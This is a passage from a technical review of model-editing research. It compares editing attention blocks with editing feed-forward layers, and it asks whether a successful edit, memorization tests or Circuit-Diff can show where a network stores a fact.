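Training the lookup layers worked best on multiple-choice questions, but training all the weights came within nine points. The lookup layers' large lead over the tracing-based choices is therefore mostly due to how badly the tracing-based choices did. In the retraining test, too, fine-tuning without localization was competitive with fine-tuning the lookup layers.

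This comparison may also use a weak version of tracing. Guo and colleagues give each part of the network a single score for its effect on the output, which mostly selected extraction layers for CounterFact facts in Llama-3-8B. Park and Jo traced the instruction-tuned version of the same model and found a strong early effect at the subject's last token. Meng and colleagues had also found an early region, along with a late one, and edited the early one. This difference in how researchers read the traces probably explains some of the lookup layers' advantage over tracing.

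Still, the results strengthen the ceiling objection. If edits that look equally good on the original prompt differ by 40 points on multiple-choice questions, a study that relies on the original prompt and close rewordings could miss a benefit of localization. Hase and colleagues did not use multiple-choice questions or retraining. But Guo and colleagues selected several layers for a whole set of facts and edited at least 16 facts together, so they did not test whether locating the mechanism can identify the best layer for one fact.

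## Attention blocks compared with feed-forward layers

Each transformer layer contains an attention block and a feed-forward layer, so an editor who has chosen a depth must still choose which of the two to change. Most of the methods described so far change the feed-forward layer, often because it is thought to work as a memory. Three studies have compared the two directly, and editing the feed-forward layer worked better in all of them. Whether these results show that a network keeps its information in feed-forward layers depends on why editing them worked better.

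### How each part writes to a position

An attention block consists of several heads that work in parallel. At position p, one head adds the vector

Σ_q α(p, q) · O V x_q

Here x_q is the vector at position q, and two matrices, the value matrix V and the output matrix O, determine what the head copies from it. The attention weight α(p, q) is the share that position q receives. For each p, these shares add up to 1. Two further matrices, the query matrix and the key matrix, determine the shares by scoring how well each pair of positions matches. (This "key" has nothing to do with the key of a lookup memory.)

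A feed-forward layer's output at each position depends only on the input vector at that position. Suppose an edit makes the layer add a vector e when it receives the vector for "Space Needle". The layer adds all of e at that position and little of it at other positions, unless their vectors are similar to the one for "Space Needle".

Suppose the editor changes V or O instead, so that a head copies e from that position. If the position's attention weight on itself is 0.2, it receives only 0.2e, so the change has to be five times as large to have the same effect there. Every later position that attends to "Space Needle" also receives some of e. The weights depend on the surrounding text, so the correction may have a fifth of its full strength in one wording and a twentieth in another.

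Attention edits are therefore likely to need larger changes and to be harder to confine than feed-forward edits. This is a difference of degree, because the attention blocks above a feed-forward edit also spread its effects to other positions.

### MEND on both kinds of matrix

Mitchell and colleagues made the comparison with MEND, an editor that learns from practice edits how to improve on fine-tuning. MEND starts from the ordinary gradient for the example to be corrected. For each token, this gradient is the product δuᵀ of the loss gradient at the matrix's output and the matrix's input. A small auxiliary network replaces these two vectors with new ones, δ̃ and ũ. The edited matrix is

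W̃ = W − α Σ δ̃ũᵀ

where the sum runs over the tokens and α is a learned step size (not an attention weight). To train the auxiliary network, Mitchell and colleagues make many practice edits and minimize

0.1 · (−log P(new answer | related input)) + (shift in the predictions on an unrelated input)

The auxiliary network thus learns to produce changes that carry over to rewordings and leave other predictions alone.

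"Fast Model Editing at Scale" normally applies MEND to the two feed-forward matrices in each of the last three layers of GPT models. In T5, a language model with a separate encoder and decoder, it edits the last two layers of each. For the comparison, it instead edits the query, key, value and output matrices in the same layers. Each edit corrects one example. The GPT models have to learn a new ten-token continuation of a Wikipedia passage, and the T5 models have to learn a new answer to a factual question. "Edit success" combines success and generalization in one measure. Drawdown is an increase in perplexity (how badly the model predicts ordinary text) for the GPT models and a loss of accuracy for T5.

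| Model | Edit success: attention | Edit success: feed-forward | Drawdown: attention | Drawdown: feed-forward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo (2.7 billion weights) | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.068 | 0.057 |
| GPT-J (6 billion) | 0.54 | 0.88 | 0.122 | 0.031 |
| T5-XL (2.8 billion) | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| T5-XXL (11 billion) | 0.78 | 0.89 | <0.001 | <0.001 |

Feed-forward edits succeeded more often in every model, by between 8 and 34 percentage points. In the GPT models, they also did less damage.

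Mitchell and colleagues give two possible explanations. One is that feed-forward layers store high-level concepts, as Geva and colleagues had suggested. The other is that feed-forward layers hold most of the weights. In the usual design, a feed-forward layer with n inputs has 4n hidden units, so its two matrices hold 8n² weights, while the four attention matrices hold 4n². The comparison doesn't control for this difference, so it can't distinguish between the two explanations.

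Edit success depended about as much on the editing method as on whether the edit was to the attention or feed-forward part of the layer. Plain fine-tuning of the feed-forward matrices reached an edit success of 0.55 in GPT-Neo and 0.58 in T5-XL, lower than MEND achieved by editing attention in the same models. In GPT-J and T5-XXL, the same fine-tuning reached 0.80 and 0.87, higher than MEND achieved by editing attention.

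MEND may also suit feed-forward matrices better. To save memory, it uses one auxiliary network for all matrices of the same shape, with small adjustments for each layer. The two feed-forward matrices have different shapes, so each kind gets its own network. In GPT-Neo and GPT-J, the four attention matrices all have the same shape, so one network would have to handle queries, keys, values and outputs, which do different jobs. Mitchell and colleagues found that sharing did little harm for feed-forward matrices in two smaller models, but they don't report testing it for attention.

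### Volleyballs in a vision transformer

The evidence from images comes from *Learning Where to Edit Vision Transformers*, in which Yang and colleagues compared which layers of ViT-B/16, a twelve-layer vision transformer, to edit for single-image corrections. To find real mistakes, they ran photographs from Flickr through ViT-B/16 and a stronger model, kept the images on which the two models' predictions differed most in meaning, and checked the labels by hand. They compared the layers on 100 photographs of volleyballs that ViT-B/16 had classified as basketballs.

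The experiment used ten overlapping groups of three consecutive layers: 1 to 3, 2 to 4, and so on up to 10 to 12. For each photograph and group, either the feed-forward layers or the attention blocks were fine-tuned. Generalization and locality were then averaged over the photographs.

Editing attention blocks preserved locality poorly. Editing feed-forward layers 8 to 10, in the upper half of the network but below the last two layers, gave the best combination of generalization and locality. Yang and colleagues chose these three layers using only one kind of error, but used them in their later experiments, including those on the other 17 groups of mistakes.

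The paper doesn't explain why attention edits did more harm. A plausible reason is that fine-tuning attention changes how the class token collects information from the image, and this may affect unrelated images as well as pictures of volleyballs.

The result may apply only to ordinary fine-tuning. In their main comparison, Yang and colleagues also tested LoRA, which adds a small trainable matrix product to existing weights, in this case the query and value matrices of all the attention blocks. These edits preserved locality but generalized poorly, which is almost the opposite of the fault seen with ordinary fine-tuning. ROME, which was designed for GPT models, edited a feed-forward layer and also generalized poorly, so choosing the feed-forward part is not enough to make an edit good.

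### Picking weights for each image

Fine-tuning three whole feed-forward layers changes about a sixth of the network's weights. Yang and colleagues trained a hypernetwork (a second network) to pick a smaller set of weights for each image. It takes the image's final features as input and outputs, for each hidden unit and each of the six feed-forward matrices, whether the weights attached to that unit may change. Fine-tuning then adjusts only the selected weights.

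Real mistakes are too scarce to train the hypernetwork, so Yang and colleagues made artificial ones by pasting a patch from one photograph onto another. Five gradient steps on the selected weights have to restore the original prediction. A penalty on the number of selected weights discourages the hypernetwork from selecting all of them.

This method gave the best trade-off between generalization and locality in their benchmark. It also selected similar weights for images with the same kind of error and less similar weights for images with different kinds. But selecting the same number of weights at random gave much worse results only when the edit could change less than 1.65% of the network. When the edit could change more, it mattered less which feed-forward weights were available.

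The hypernetwork can make a correction more selective within the layers that Yang and colleagues had already chosen. Because it could not select attention weights, its success provides no further evidence about whether to edit attention blocks or feed-forward layers.

### One channel against one unit

Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, made the most closely matched comparison. It pairs a single hidden unit of a feed-forward layer with a single channel of an attention head, which is one of the numbers that the head computes at each position. Both have a reading vector w and a writing vector c. At position p, a unit adds

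GELU(w·x_p) · c

and a channel adds

(Σ_q α(p, q) w·x_q) · c

GELU is a smooth function that lets positive numbers through and keeps negative ones close to zero. The vectors w and c have the same length in a channel as in a unit, so an editor has the same number of weights to set in either.

Oskin trained a twelve-layer language model of GPT-2's smallest size and taught it arbitrary associations of the form "after token A, predict token B". These were new behaviours for randomly paired common tokens, not corrections of real mistakes. Each edit followed the same steps:

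1. Find a spare unit or channel in the chosen layer, meaning the one that is least active on ordinary text.
2. Set w to the typical vector that the layer receives when A is the current token, minus the average over other tokens.
3. Set c to the direction that raises the score of B at the output, multiplied by a chosen strength.

An edit passed if B entered the model's top ten predictions where A occurred, B did not become more likely elsewhere, and the model's loss on other text rose by less than 10%. The pass rate was 32% for edits to feed-forward units and 10% for edits to attention channels.

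The next table shows typical results at the lowest strength that worked for each. A rank of 1 means B is the model's top prediction. The unedited model's loss was 3.173.

| Edited component | Strength | Rank of B after A | Rank of B elsewhere | Loss after edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward unit | 1 | 578 → 1 | 778 → 782 | 3.181 |
| Attention channel | 8 | 108 → 1 | 826 → 1142 | 3.501 |

The channel needed eight times the strength and raised the loss by about 10%, compared with 0.25% for the unit. An increase that large is around the test's limit, so the limit itself probably accounts for some of the failures.

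The channel needs such a strong edit because it averages over positions. At a position with token A, it collects part of its signal from other positions, where the token is usually something else. Oskin measured a typical signal of 0.38 where A was the current token and −0.06 where A was absent. This difference is about a third of what a feed-forward unit delivers. Away from A, B fell in rank, although a mechanism that mixes positions might be expected to make B more likely everywhere. The main problem was the weak signal at positions with A, where the edit was supposed to work.

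Channels were much easier to edit when Oskin only amplified what they already did. Multiplying a channel's output raised the tokens it normally promotes in 88% to 91% of trials, nearly as often as for units (93% to 94%), though by only about a quarter as much. Oskin had to account for the sign of the channel's signal, because amplifying a negative signal lowers those tokens instead. Attention can therefore be edited in some ways, but it is difficult to make one channel respond to a new token.

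### Choosing the head and changing where it looks

If dilution is the problem, a head that attends mostly to the current position should be easier to edit. Oskin put the same reading vector into one channel of every head and compared what each head collected with the value at the current position. The correlation ranged from −0.02 to 0.75, so heads varied from delivering almost nothing about the current token to delivering a good deal.

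The choice of head made a large difference. In a separate set of trials, editing the least active channel in the layer passed the test only 1% of the time. Editing the head that most clearly picked up A raised the signal from 0.30 to 1.53 and the pass rate from 1% to 8%. Testing only the least active channel would therefore understate how often such edits work in attention, although most attempts failed even with the better head.

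Oskin then changed the head's query and key weights along with what it writes. The edit adds a term to the score that position p gives to position q:

new score = old score + κ (k·x_q)(w·x_p)

Here k matches positions that contain a chosen token C, w determines which positions attend to C, and κ sets the strength. The head converts scores into shares of attention through an exponential function, so a moderate increase in a score can have a large effect. If a head attends equally to 50 positions, each has a share of 2%. Raising one position's score by 4 multiplies its weight by about 55 before rescaling, so its share rises to 55/(55 + 49), or 53%.

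The right κ differs between heads because their ordinary scores differ in size by orders of magnitude. A value that hardly affects one head can make another attend only to C. Oskin therefore set κ relative to the usual spread of each head's scores. At intermediate values of κ, the new term combined with the head's existing bias toward nearby positions, so the head attended to recent occurrences of C.

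In the successful edits, the attention head only wrote a marker, a randomly chosen direction that the rest of the model does not use. A new feed-forward unit in a higher layer detected the marker and raised the score of the target token. In one example, a head in layer 8 marked occurrences of "did" and a unit in layer 10 raised the score of "good". The rank of "good" rose from 920 to 3 at the marked positions and changed from 1751 to 1816 elsewhere. The model's loss increased by about 3.5%. Of 24 token combinations, 96% had at least one setting that brought the target into the top ten, but only 54% had one that did so with a loss increase below 10%.

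This arrangement can make a prediction depend on an earlier token, which a feed-forward edit alone can't easily do. Oskin tried to make the model predict a target at token A only if C had occurred within the previous 48 tokens. Of 90 attempts, 28 passed. None passed when Oskin made the same feed-forward changes but left the attention head unedited, because the unit then had no marker indicating that C had occurred.

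These pass rates aren't comparable to the earlier 32% and 10%, because the task is harder and the edit changes two layers. They show that attention can carry a condition from one part of a text to another. That would help someone correct a single wrong answer mainly if the correction should depend on an earlier word that the network doesn't already carry to the position where it is needed.

### Stored information, number of weights or method

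Of the three comparisons, only Oskin's controls for the number of weights. The feed-forward advantage remained, so the number of weights can't be the whole explanation.

The other two studies provide weaker evidence on the same point. For each token and matrix, MEND computes one vector as long as the matrix's input and one as long as its output, rather than setting each weight separately. With token vectors of n entries, that comes to 10n numbers for the two feed-forward matrices and 8n for the four attention matrices, a much smaller gap than the one between 8n² and 4n² weights. The larger hidden layer may still help because it gives the second feed-forward matrix longer input vectors, which may make it easier to separate the edited example from others.

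In the vision transformer, the three attention blocks hold roughly 8% of the network's weights, about half as many as the three feed-forward layers. Yang and colleagues edited a similar share, 8.25%, when they allowed only half of the feed-forward weights to change. Allowing fewer feed-forward weights to change improved locality and weakened generalization. If attention's smaller size explained its results, attention edits should therefore have preserved locality better than edits to whole feed-forward layers, but they preserved it worse. This isn't a direct test, because the experiments with fewer editable weights covered all 18 groups of mistakes and edited selected weights rather than a smaller layer.

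Stored information can't explain Oskin's result either, because the model held no association between the random token pairs and the edits used spare components that had done almost nothing before. Adding the new associations still worked about three times as often in feed-forward units as in attention components. Causal tracing is separate evidence that feed-forward layers contribute much of a model's factual knowledge, but they could be easier to edit even if they stored none of it.

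A more likely explanation is that a feed-forward unit can respond strongly at one position and output almost nothing at the others. Oskin tested how much this near-zero output matters by training models with different activation functions. A sigmoid unit, for example, returns 0.5 when its input is zero, so an installed unit promotes B at every position. In the four models with other functions, the pass rate was 0% for both feed-forward units and attention channels. After Oskin gave the units a threshold and cancelled their constant output elsewhere in the layer, 27% to 36% of the feed-forward edits passed. In the original model, the threshold alone raised the pass rate from 25% to 75% in the same set of trials.

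Improving the method for feed-forward units thus changed the result by more than 22 percentage points, the original gap between units and channels. A similar correction did not fix attention edits in three of the models with other activation functions. But the heads in those models also squashed the values they copied into the range 0 to 1, which left little difference between positions with A and positions without it.

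The feed-forward advantage therefore probably comes partly from how the layer works and partly from methods that exploit it. Most editing methods rely on making a component respond to one vector at one position, which suits a feed-forward layer. They would also need to adjust the attention weights to use a head properly. The search over 160 locations per language model also mostly selected feed-forward matrices, but it used the same fine-tuning procedure at every location. A fairer comparison would correct the same real errors in each component, using a method designed for that component and an equal number of editable weights.

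## What a successful edit shows about where information is stored

Some researchers use causal tracing to decide where to edit. Others infer from a successful edit at some layer that the information was stored there. Meng and colleagues took ROME's success in the middle feed-forward layers as confirmation that these layers store facts. Datta and colleagues present their golden layers as evidence of how models organize knowledge across layers. *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* concludes that knowledge is spread over many layers because editing a fixed layer gave the worst results. All three conclusions go beyond what the experiments show, partly because "stored" can mean several things.

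### Four claims about a layer

Someone who says that a layer stores a fact may be making any of these claims:

- Storage: the layer's weights contain the information, because training put it there.
- Carrying: the layer's activations, the vectors it outputs for a given input, contain the information.
- Sufficiency: changing this layer is enough to change the network's output.
- Necessity: nobody can change the output without changing this layer.

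On its own, a successful edit shows only that changing the network at that location is enough to correct the prediction. Hase and colleagues point out that it doesn't show whether editing another location would have worked as well or better. In their view, causal tracing shows where a network carries information, while editing shows where to intervene. If these are different questions, a successful edit doesn't support the result of a trace.

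In the two-layer example, editing the head raised the score of the input e from 1 to 3, and so did editing the hidden layer. Since either edit was enough, neither particular layer had to be changed. We therefore can't tell from the edits which layer stored the original score, and the question may have no answer. The score is a hidden unit's output multiplied by a weight in the head. Doubling the weights into that unit and halving its weight in the head leaves every output of the network unchanged.

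An edit to a single layer can also succeed by using a difference between inputs that the layer carries but the unedited network does not use. Makelov and colleagues describe the dormant pathways that make this possible.

### The best edit at a random location

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested whether a successful edit shows where a general behaviour, truthfulness, is located in a model. They used Alpaca-7B, a language model with 32 layers and 32 attention heads in each layer, and TruthfulQA, 817 questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions.

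Wang and Veitch began with an existing method called inference-time intervention. It trains a probe on each of the 1,024 attention heads to distinguish truthful from false answers, then selects the 16 heads with the most accurate probes. While the model writes, the method shifts the output of these heads towards their average output for truthful answers. This made the model's answers more truthful. When they applied the same method to 16 random heads, in 16 separate draws, it worked much worse and often had no noticeable effect, so the selected heads seemed special.

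The comparison was biased against the random heads, however. The method uses the same activations to select the heads and to calculate the shift. If a head's probe is inaccurate, the calculated shift may be mostly noise, so the edit can fail even if a better edit to the same head would work. Wang and Veitch therefore searched for the best edit at each location.

They paired truthful answers with false ones and trained a small weight change. For each pair, let s be the increase in log(P(truthful)/P(false)) that the edit causes. Training minimizes the sum over all pairs of

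(s − 1/(2τ))²

The constant τ sets the target increase. At τ = 0.1 the target is 5, so the odds in favour of the truthful answer should rise by a factor of about 148 and no more.

The edit is a rank-one change to the matrix W that combines the outputs of a layer's heads. If o is the vector of all these outputs, the edited attention block adds

(a·o) W b

where a and b are trained vectors. Each head has its own part of b. Wang and Veitch set b to zero for all heads except the chosen ones, so the edit can only add vectors that those heads could have written.

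Without this restriction, the edit made the model's answers almost ideally truthful and informative. Restricting it to the 16 selected heads worked about as well, but so did restricting it to 16 random heads in many cases, including the same random heads that had seemed useless before. Wang and Veitch then tested 24 random heads one at a time. Five of them matched the unrestricted edit, and none of the five had an accurate probe. If the sample is representative, about 200 of the model's heads would work equally well, so a successful edit at one of them can't show that the model stores truthfulness there.

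The location still matters to some extent, since 19 of the 24 heads did not match the unrestricted edit. The strength of an edit to a single head can also depend on the outputs of all 32 heads in the layer, because the restriction applies to b but not to a. Edits to some random heads may therefore have succeeded by using information from other heads in the layer. Wang and Veitch trained each edit on thousands of answer pairs, so their results don't show how many heads could be edited to correct one particular answer.

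The selected heads kept a small advantage when Wang and Veitch measured the probabilities of fixed answers instead of judging the text the model generated. Wang and Veitch suggest that these heads may have more to do with what the model "knows" than with what it generates, but they don't consider this rigorous evidence of where the information is stored.

### Wrong labels that a classifier memorized

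Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023), in *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, tested more directly where information is stored. They trained two sizes of ResNet and a vision transformer on small images, 10% of which had random wrong labels. A network that learns to label a photograph of a cat "truck" must have memorized that image, because nothing in it suggests that label. Earlier research had suggested that these kinds of networks memorize unusual examples in their last layers.

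In one test, the researchers reset a single layer of the trained network to its weights from an earlier epoch (one pass through the training data). The network had reproduced fewer than 20% of the wrong labels until epoch 30 of training, yet the researchers could reset individual layers to an epoch before that without losing the wrong labels. Resetting the last layers had little effect. The layers that did matter varied between networks and were also important for correctly labelled images, so this test can't distinguish a layer that stores the wrong labels from one that the whole network depends on.

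The researchers then reset one layer to its random starting weights, froze all the others, and retrained the reset layer on correctly labelled images only. For most layers of ResNet-9, including the last few, the network again gave nearly all the mislabelled images their wrong labels. The reset layer could not have learned these labels, because it was retrained without those images.

Suppose an image of a cat is mislabelled as a truck, and the frozen layers give it the same features as a real truck. Any head that learns to recognize trucks will then call this cat a truck, even if the head has no record of the wrong label.

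The retraining test is conclusive only when the wrong labels return, which proves that the other layers contain enough information to produce them. If they don't return, the reset layer may have stored them, or training may have settled on weights that don't work with the information in the frozen layers, since many different weights can fit the correctly labelled images. The latter happened with layer 5 on MNIST. At one point during retraining, the network gave over 70% of the wrong labels, but training moved away from those weights, and by the end the network gave fewer than 10%.

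Even when the labels return, the original layer may have held a second copy of the information, so the test can show only that the layer was not the sole place it was stored.

Correcting a prediction by editing a layer does not show that the layer stored the error. Editing the head can correct the prediction for any single image with non-zero features, yet the network did not need its last layers to store the wrong labels.

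### A few neurons, or a place chosen in advance

Maini and colleagues also looked for the neurons behind each prediction of a ResNet-9 trained on CIFAR-10, treating each channel in a convolutional layer as one neuron. They used gradients to find the neuron that mattered most for one image but least for the others, set its output to zero, and repeated this until the predicted class changed. This took an average of 5.1 neurons for mislabelled images and 15.7 for correctly labelled ones. Removing the neurons for a mislabelled image also did less damage to other predictions than removing those for a correctly labelled one. For both kinds of image, the neurons were scattered over similar layers.

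Maini and colleagues conclude that a few neurons in various layers are responsible for memorization. But removing neurons is also an intervention, so the result shows only that changing these neurons is enough to change the prediction. The network may also be less certain about mislabelled images, in which case removing almost any small group of useful neurons might change the prediction.

Their last experiment is stronger evidence because they chose where the information would be stored before training began. Some neurons in each layer were active for all images. They also assigned each image a few extra neurons that were active only when the network trained on that image. After training, they switched off all the extra neurons. The table shows accuracy in percent before and after this step. For the wrong labels, "accuracy" means how often the network reproduces them.

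| Dataset | Wrong labels: before | Wrong labels: after | Correct labels: before | Correct labels: after | New images: before | New images: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.3 | 3.1 | 99.9 | 90.8 | 79.3 | 82.7 |
| MNIST | 100 | 0.1 | 100 | 99.2 | 99.0 | 99.3 |
| SVHN | 99.6 | 1.4 | 99.9 | 95.8 | 89.5 | 89.6 |

The network stopped predicting almost all the wrong labels and became slightly more accurate on new images. Most of the images it now got wrong, among those presumed to be correctly labelled, were ambiguous, unusual or mislabelled, so it had probably memorized their labels too.

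*LACUNA* takes the same approach with language models. *Mitigating Memorization in LLMs using Activation Steering* (2025) describes two earlier benchmarks by Chang and colleagues, one that also plants information in a known location and one that deletes neurons. In those tests, localization methods could find neurons that contributed to a memorized text, but removing them often damaged the memory of other texts too. Planting information lets researchers test their methods against a known answer, but it doesn't show where ordinary training would have put the information.

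### Old answers that come back

An edit can succeed while the old information remains in the network. Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025) call this "superficial editing" in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*. In their example, a model edited to change the US president from Joe Biden to Donald Trump completes "The President of the United States is" correctly. But if the question "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" comes before that prompt, the model answers Biden again.

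The tests used three kinds of opening text: a Wikipedia summary of the old answer, the old answer repeated, and a question containing the old answer. The table shows how often, in percent, LLaMA3-8B returned to the old answer on facts from CounterFact. All four methods succeeded on 100% of the usual prompts. AlphaEdit, a later method, constrains the weight change to protect other knowledge.

| Method | Wikipedia summary | Repetition | Question |
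|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 49.5 | 30.7 | 29.1 |
| ROME | 55.0 | 61.7 | 38.4 |
| MEMIT | 52.8 | 40.2 | 37.2 |
| AlphaEdit | 72.5 | 68.2 | 34.5 |

Xie and colleagues built the test from cases where the old answer had already returned after a ROME edit, so these figures don't estimate how often that happens in ordinary use.

To find out why the old answer remained more likely than the new one after an edit, the researchers examined what each part of the model contributes at the last position of the prompt. In later layers, the feed-forward blocks made the old answer less likely, while some attention blocks made it more likely. The researchers then set to zero the outputs of the attention heads that most strongly favoured the old answer. In LLaMA3-8B edited with ROME, this reduced the average probability of the old answer from 57.2% to 35.6% and raised that of the new answer from 16.5%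 to 20.7%. These heads are therefore part of the cause, but the old answer was still more likely than the new one without them.

The late heads carry the old answer, but they may not store it. All three kinds of opening text mention the old answer, so the heads could be copying it from the prompt. Replacing it there with a third name, such as another politician's, would test this. If the model then gave that name as often as it had given the old answer, the return of "Joe Biden" would be weak evidence about what the edit had left behind.

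Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, provide better evidence because their prompts don't mention the old answer. They used 3,000 edits to different facts to train a single mask that sets some of the edited matrix's weights to zero, then applied it to edits it had not been trained on. In GPT-2 XL, removing 10% of the edited layer's weights made the old answer more likely than the new one again after 82% of ROME edits. For MEMIT, a mask on just one of the edited layers reversed 74% of edits.

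The same mask worked for many facts it had never been trained on, so the old answers must have survived in the remaining weights rather than coming from the mask. This fits ROME's formula, which adds to the existing weights instead of replacing them. Holmov and colleagues argue that the edit adds an unusually strong signal that dominates attention in later layers. In GPT-2 XL, the right answer had an average probability of 4.5% before editing, while the inserted answer averaged 86.6% after a ROME edit. When the researchers applied the mask before editing, success fell from 98% to 38%.

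These edits overrode the old answer without removing it, so their success can't show that the old answer was stored in the edited layer. It doesn't rule this out either, because most of that layer's original weights remain.

### Circuit-Diff

In *Circuit-Diff* (September 2026), Friedman and Song use edits to locate knowledge by editing a fact with MEMIT and looking for changes throughout the model, rather than inferring the location from the edit's success.

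One study uses Gemma-2-2B and a cross-layer transcoder, an auxiliary network that approximates the model's feed-forward layers with 426,000 features that are easier to interpret. The researchers graph how strongly each active feature influences the others and the answer, then compare the graphs from before and after the edit, using the same prompt and transcoder for both. Features that disappear after the edit may represent the old knowledge, and features that appear may represent the new.

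After an edit that made the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome instead of Paris, the top feature on the list of those that disappeared responds to text such as "Grand Palais at Paris", and the top feature on the list of those that appeared responds to mentions of Rome in Italy. Further down the lists are features for the French Revolution, Roman mythology and the papacy.

A raw comparison selects far too many features. Over 500 edits, it classed 94.4% of the features in the edited model's graph as newly appeared. Friedman and Song therefore also measure how much features change on prompts about neighbouring subjects, which the edit should not affect. They keep only features whose change is larger than 99% of the changes on those prompts. This reduces the share that appeared to 14.0%, and the share that disappeared from 27.2% to 3.2%.

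To test whether the selected features affect the answer, the researchers changed the top 5% of them together in the unedited model. For comparison, they changed the same number of features, chosen for their influence on the answer without comparing the graphs. The table shows the typical change, over 24 edits, in an answer's score relative to the average score of all tokens.

| Effect | Circuit-Diff | Most influential features |
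|---|---|---|
| Rise in new answer, all features | 9.98 | 5.90 |
| Rise in new answer, filtered features | 8.16 | 4.94 |
| Fall in old answer, all features | 42.4 | 41.3 |
| Fall in old answer, filtered features | 24.8 | 35.3 |

Circuit-Diff was better than ranking features by influence at finding features that promote the new answer, but equal or worse at finding those that support the old one. The model had learned only the old answer in training, so ranking by influence is at least as good for locating learned knowledge, and it doesn't require an edit.

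The method only partly escapes the objection to inferring storage from edits. In the Eiffel Tower example, many of the new features appeared in layers 7 to 10 at the subject's last token, where MEMIT had made its changes, so their location shows where the editor wrote. Features for Rome near the output may appear simply because the model is about to say "Rome". Friedman and Song recognize part of this problem. One early feature appeared in 12 of 25 edits to unrelated facts, and they advise readers to discount such features because they probably reflect the act of editing. A stronger filter would be to make the same factual change at several depths and keep only the features that change every time.

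The transcoder also becomes less reliable after the edit. A score for how well its features account for the model's answer fell by about 0.3 on edited prompts but hardly changed on neighbouring ones. Circuit-Diff can suggest which features carry related ideas, but it can't establish which weights stored the original fact.

### What a fair comparison of layers could establish

The best defence of using edits as evidence is that comparing edits at all layers can reveal more than a single successful edit can. If the best possible edit worked at only one layer, that kind of edit would have to change that layer. This seems unlikely for simple facts, since edits succeed at almost every layer. But layers where edits succeed equally often may still differ in how well the edits generalize, what side effects they have, or how easily the old answer returns.

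Such a comparison must test every layer fairly. *HiEdit* (2026) trains an editor to choose which layers to change for each fact in a long series of edits, and compares it with two versions that use random layers. One version uses random layers only when it makes the edits. The other is also trained with random layers, which makes the comparison fairer because the editor has been trained to work with them. HiEdit did better than both. In a small sample, it tended to choose layers 20 and 24 for facts about music and layers 14 and 15 for facts about diseases. This suggests that the best layers differ between subjects, but HiEdit may have learned where new edits interfere least with earlier ones rather than where the model stores each subject.

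Matching edits by size is hard because the length of a weight change depends on how the network is scaled. In the two-layer example, the smallest correction had a length of 2 in the head and 0.89 in the hidden layer. Doubling the weights into the first hidden unit and halving its weight in the head changes no output, but it turns these lengths into 1 and 1.79. The hidden layer now needs the larger edit, although both edits affect every input exactly as before. A fair comparison should therefore match edits by how much they change the chosen answer, then measure their effects on other inputs.

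An editing experiment also needs a control for the effects of changing weights at all. *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad* (2026), which studies the harm from many edits, includes one. After 1,000 edits with AlphaEdit, a model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, fell from 63% to between 25% and 52% in three runs. Random changes to the weights left it between 61% and 63%. The paper also separates MEMIT's changes by layer. Neither the change to any single layer nor the changes to all layers but one reproduced the full harm. The paper concludes that no layer is necessary, but if leaving out any one layer prevents the full harm, then every layer is necessary for the full harm, so a claim of necessity has to specify the effect.

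The most useful control would be adding a fact that the model never learned. Some layers may be easy places to add any association, as Oskin's experiments with random word pairs suggest. If the same layers work best, by the same margins, for both changing a learned fact and adding a new one, the results reflect how easy the layers are to edit. If a layer has an extra advantage only for learned facts, that is some evidence that the model already used it for those facts. Researchers could test this reasoning on a network with planted information, where they know which layer should stand out.

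They should also test whether the old answer is gone. When Guo and colleagues retrained edited models, fewer old answers returned after edits to the fact lookup layers. This test gives better evidence about where information is stored than success on the original prompt does.

Even if only one layer can be edited successfully, the information may be stored elsewhere. Sotoudeh and Thakur's method could repair the collision-avoidance network only at the last layer, but earlier layers may have produced the faulty advice and still been impossible to repair.
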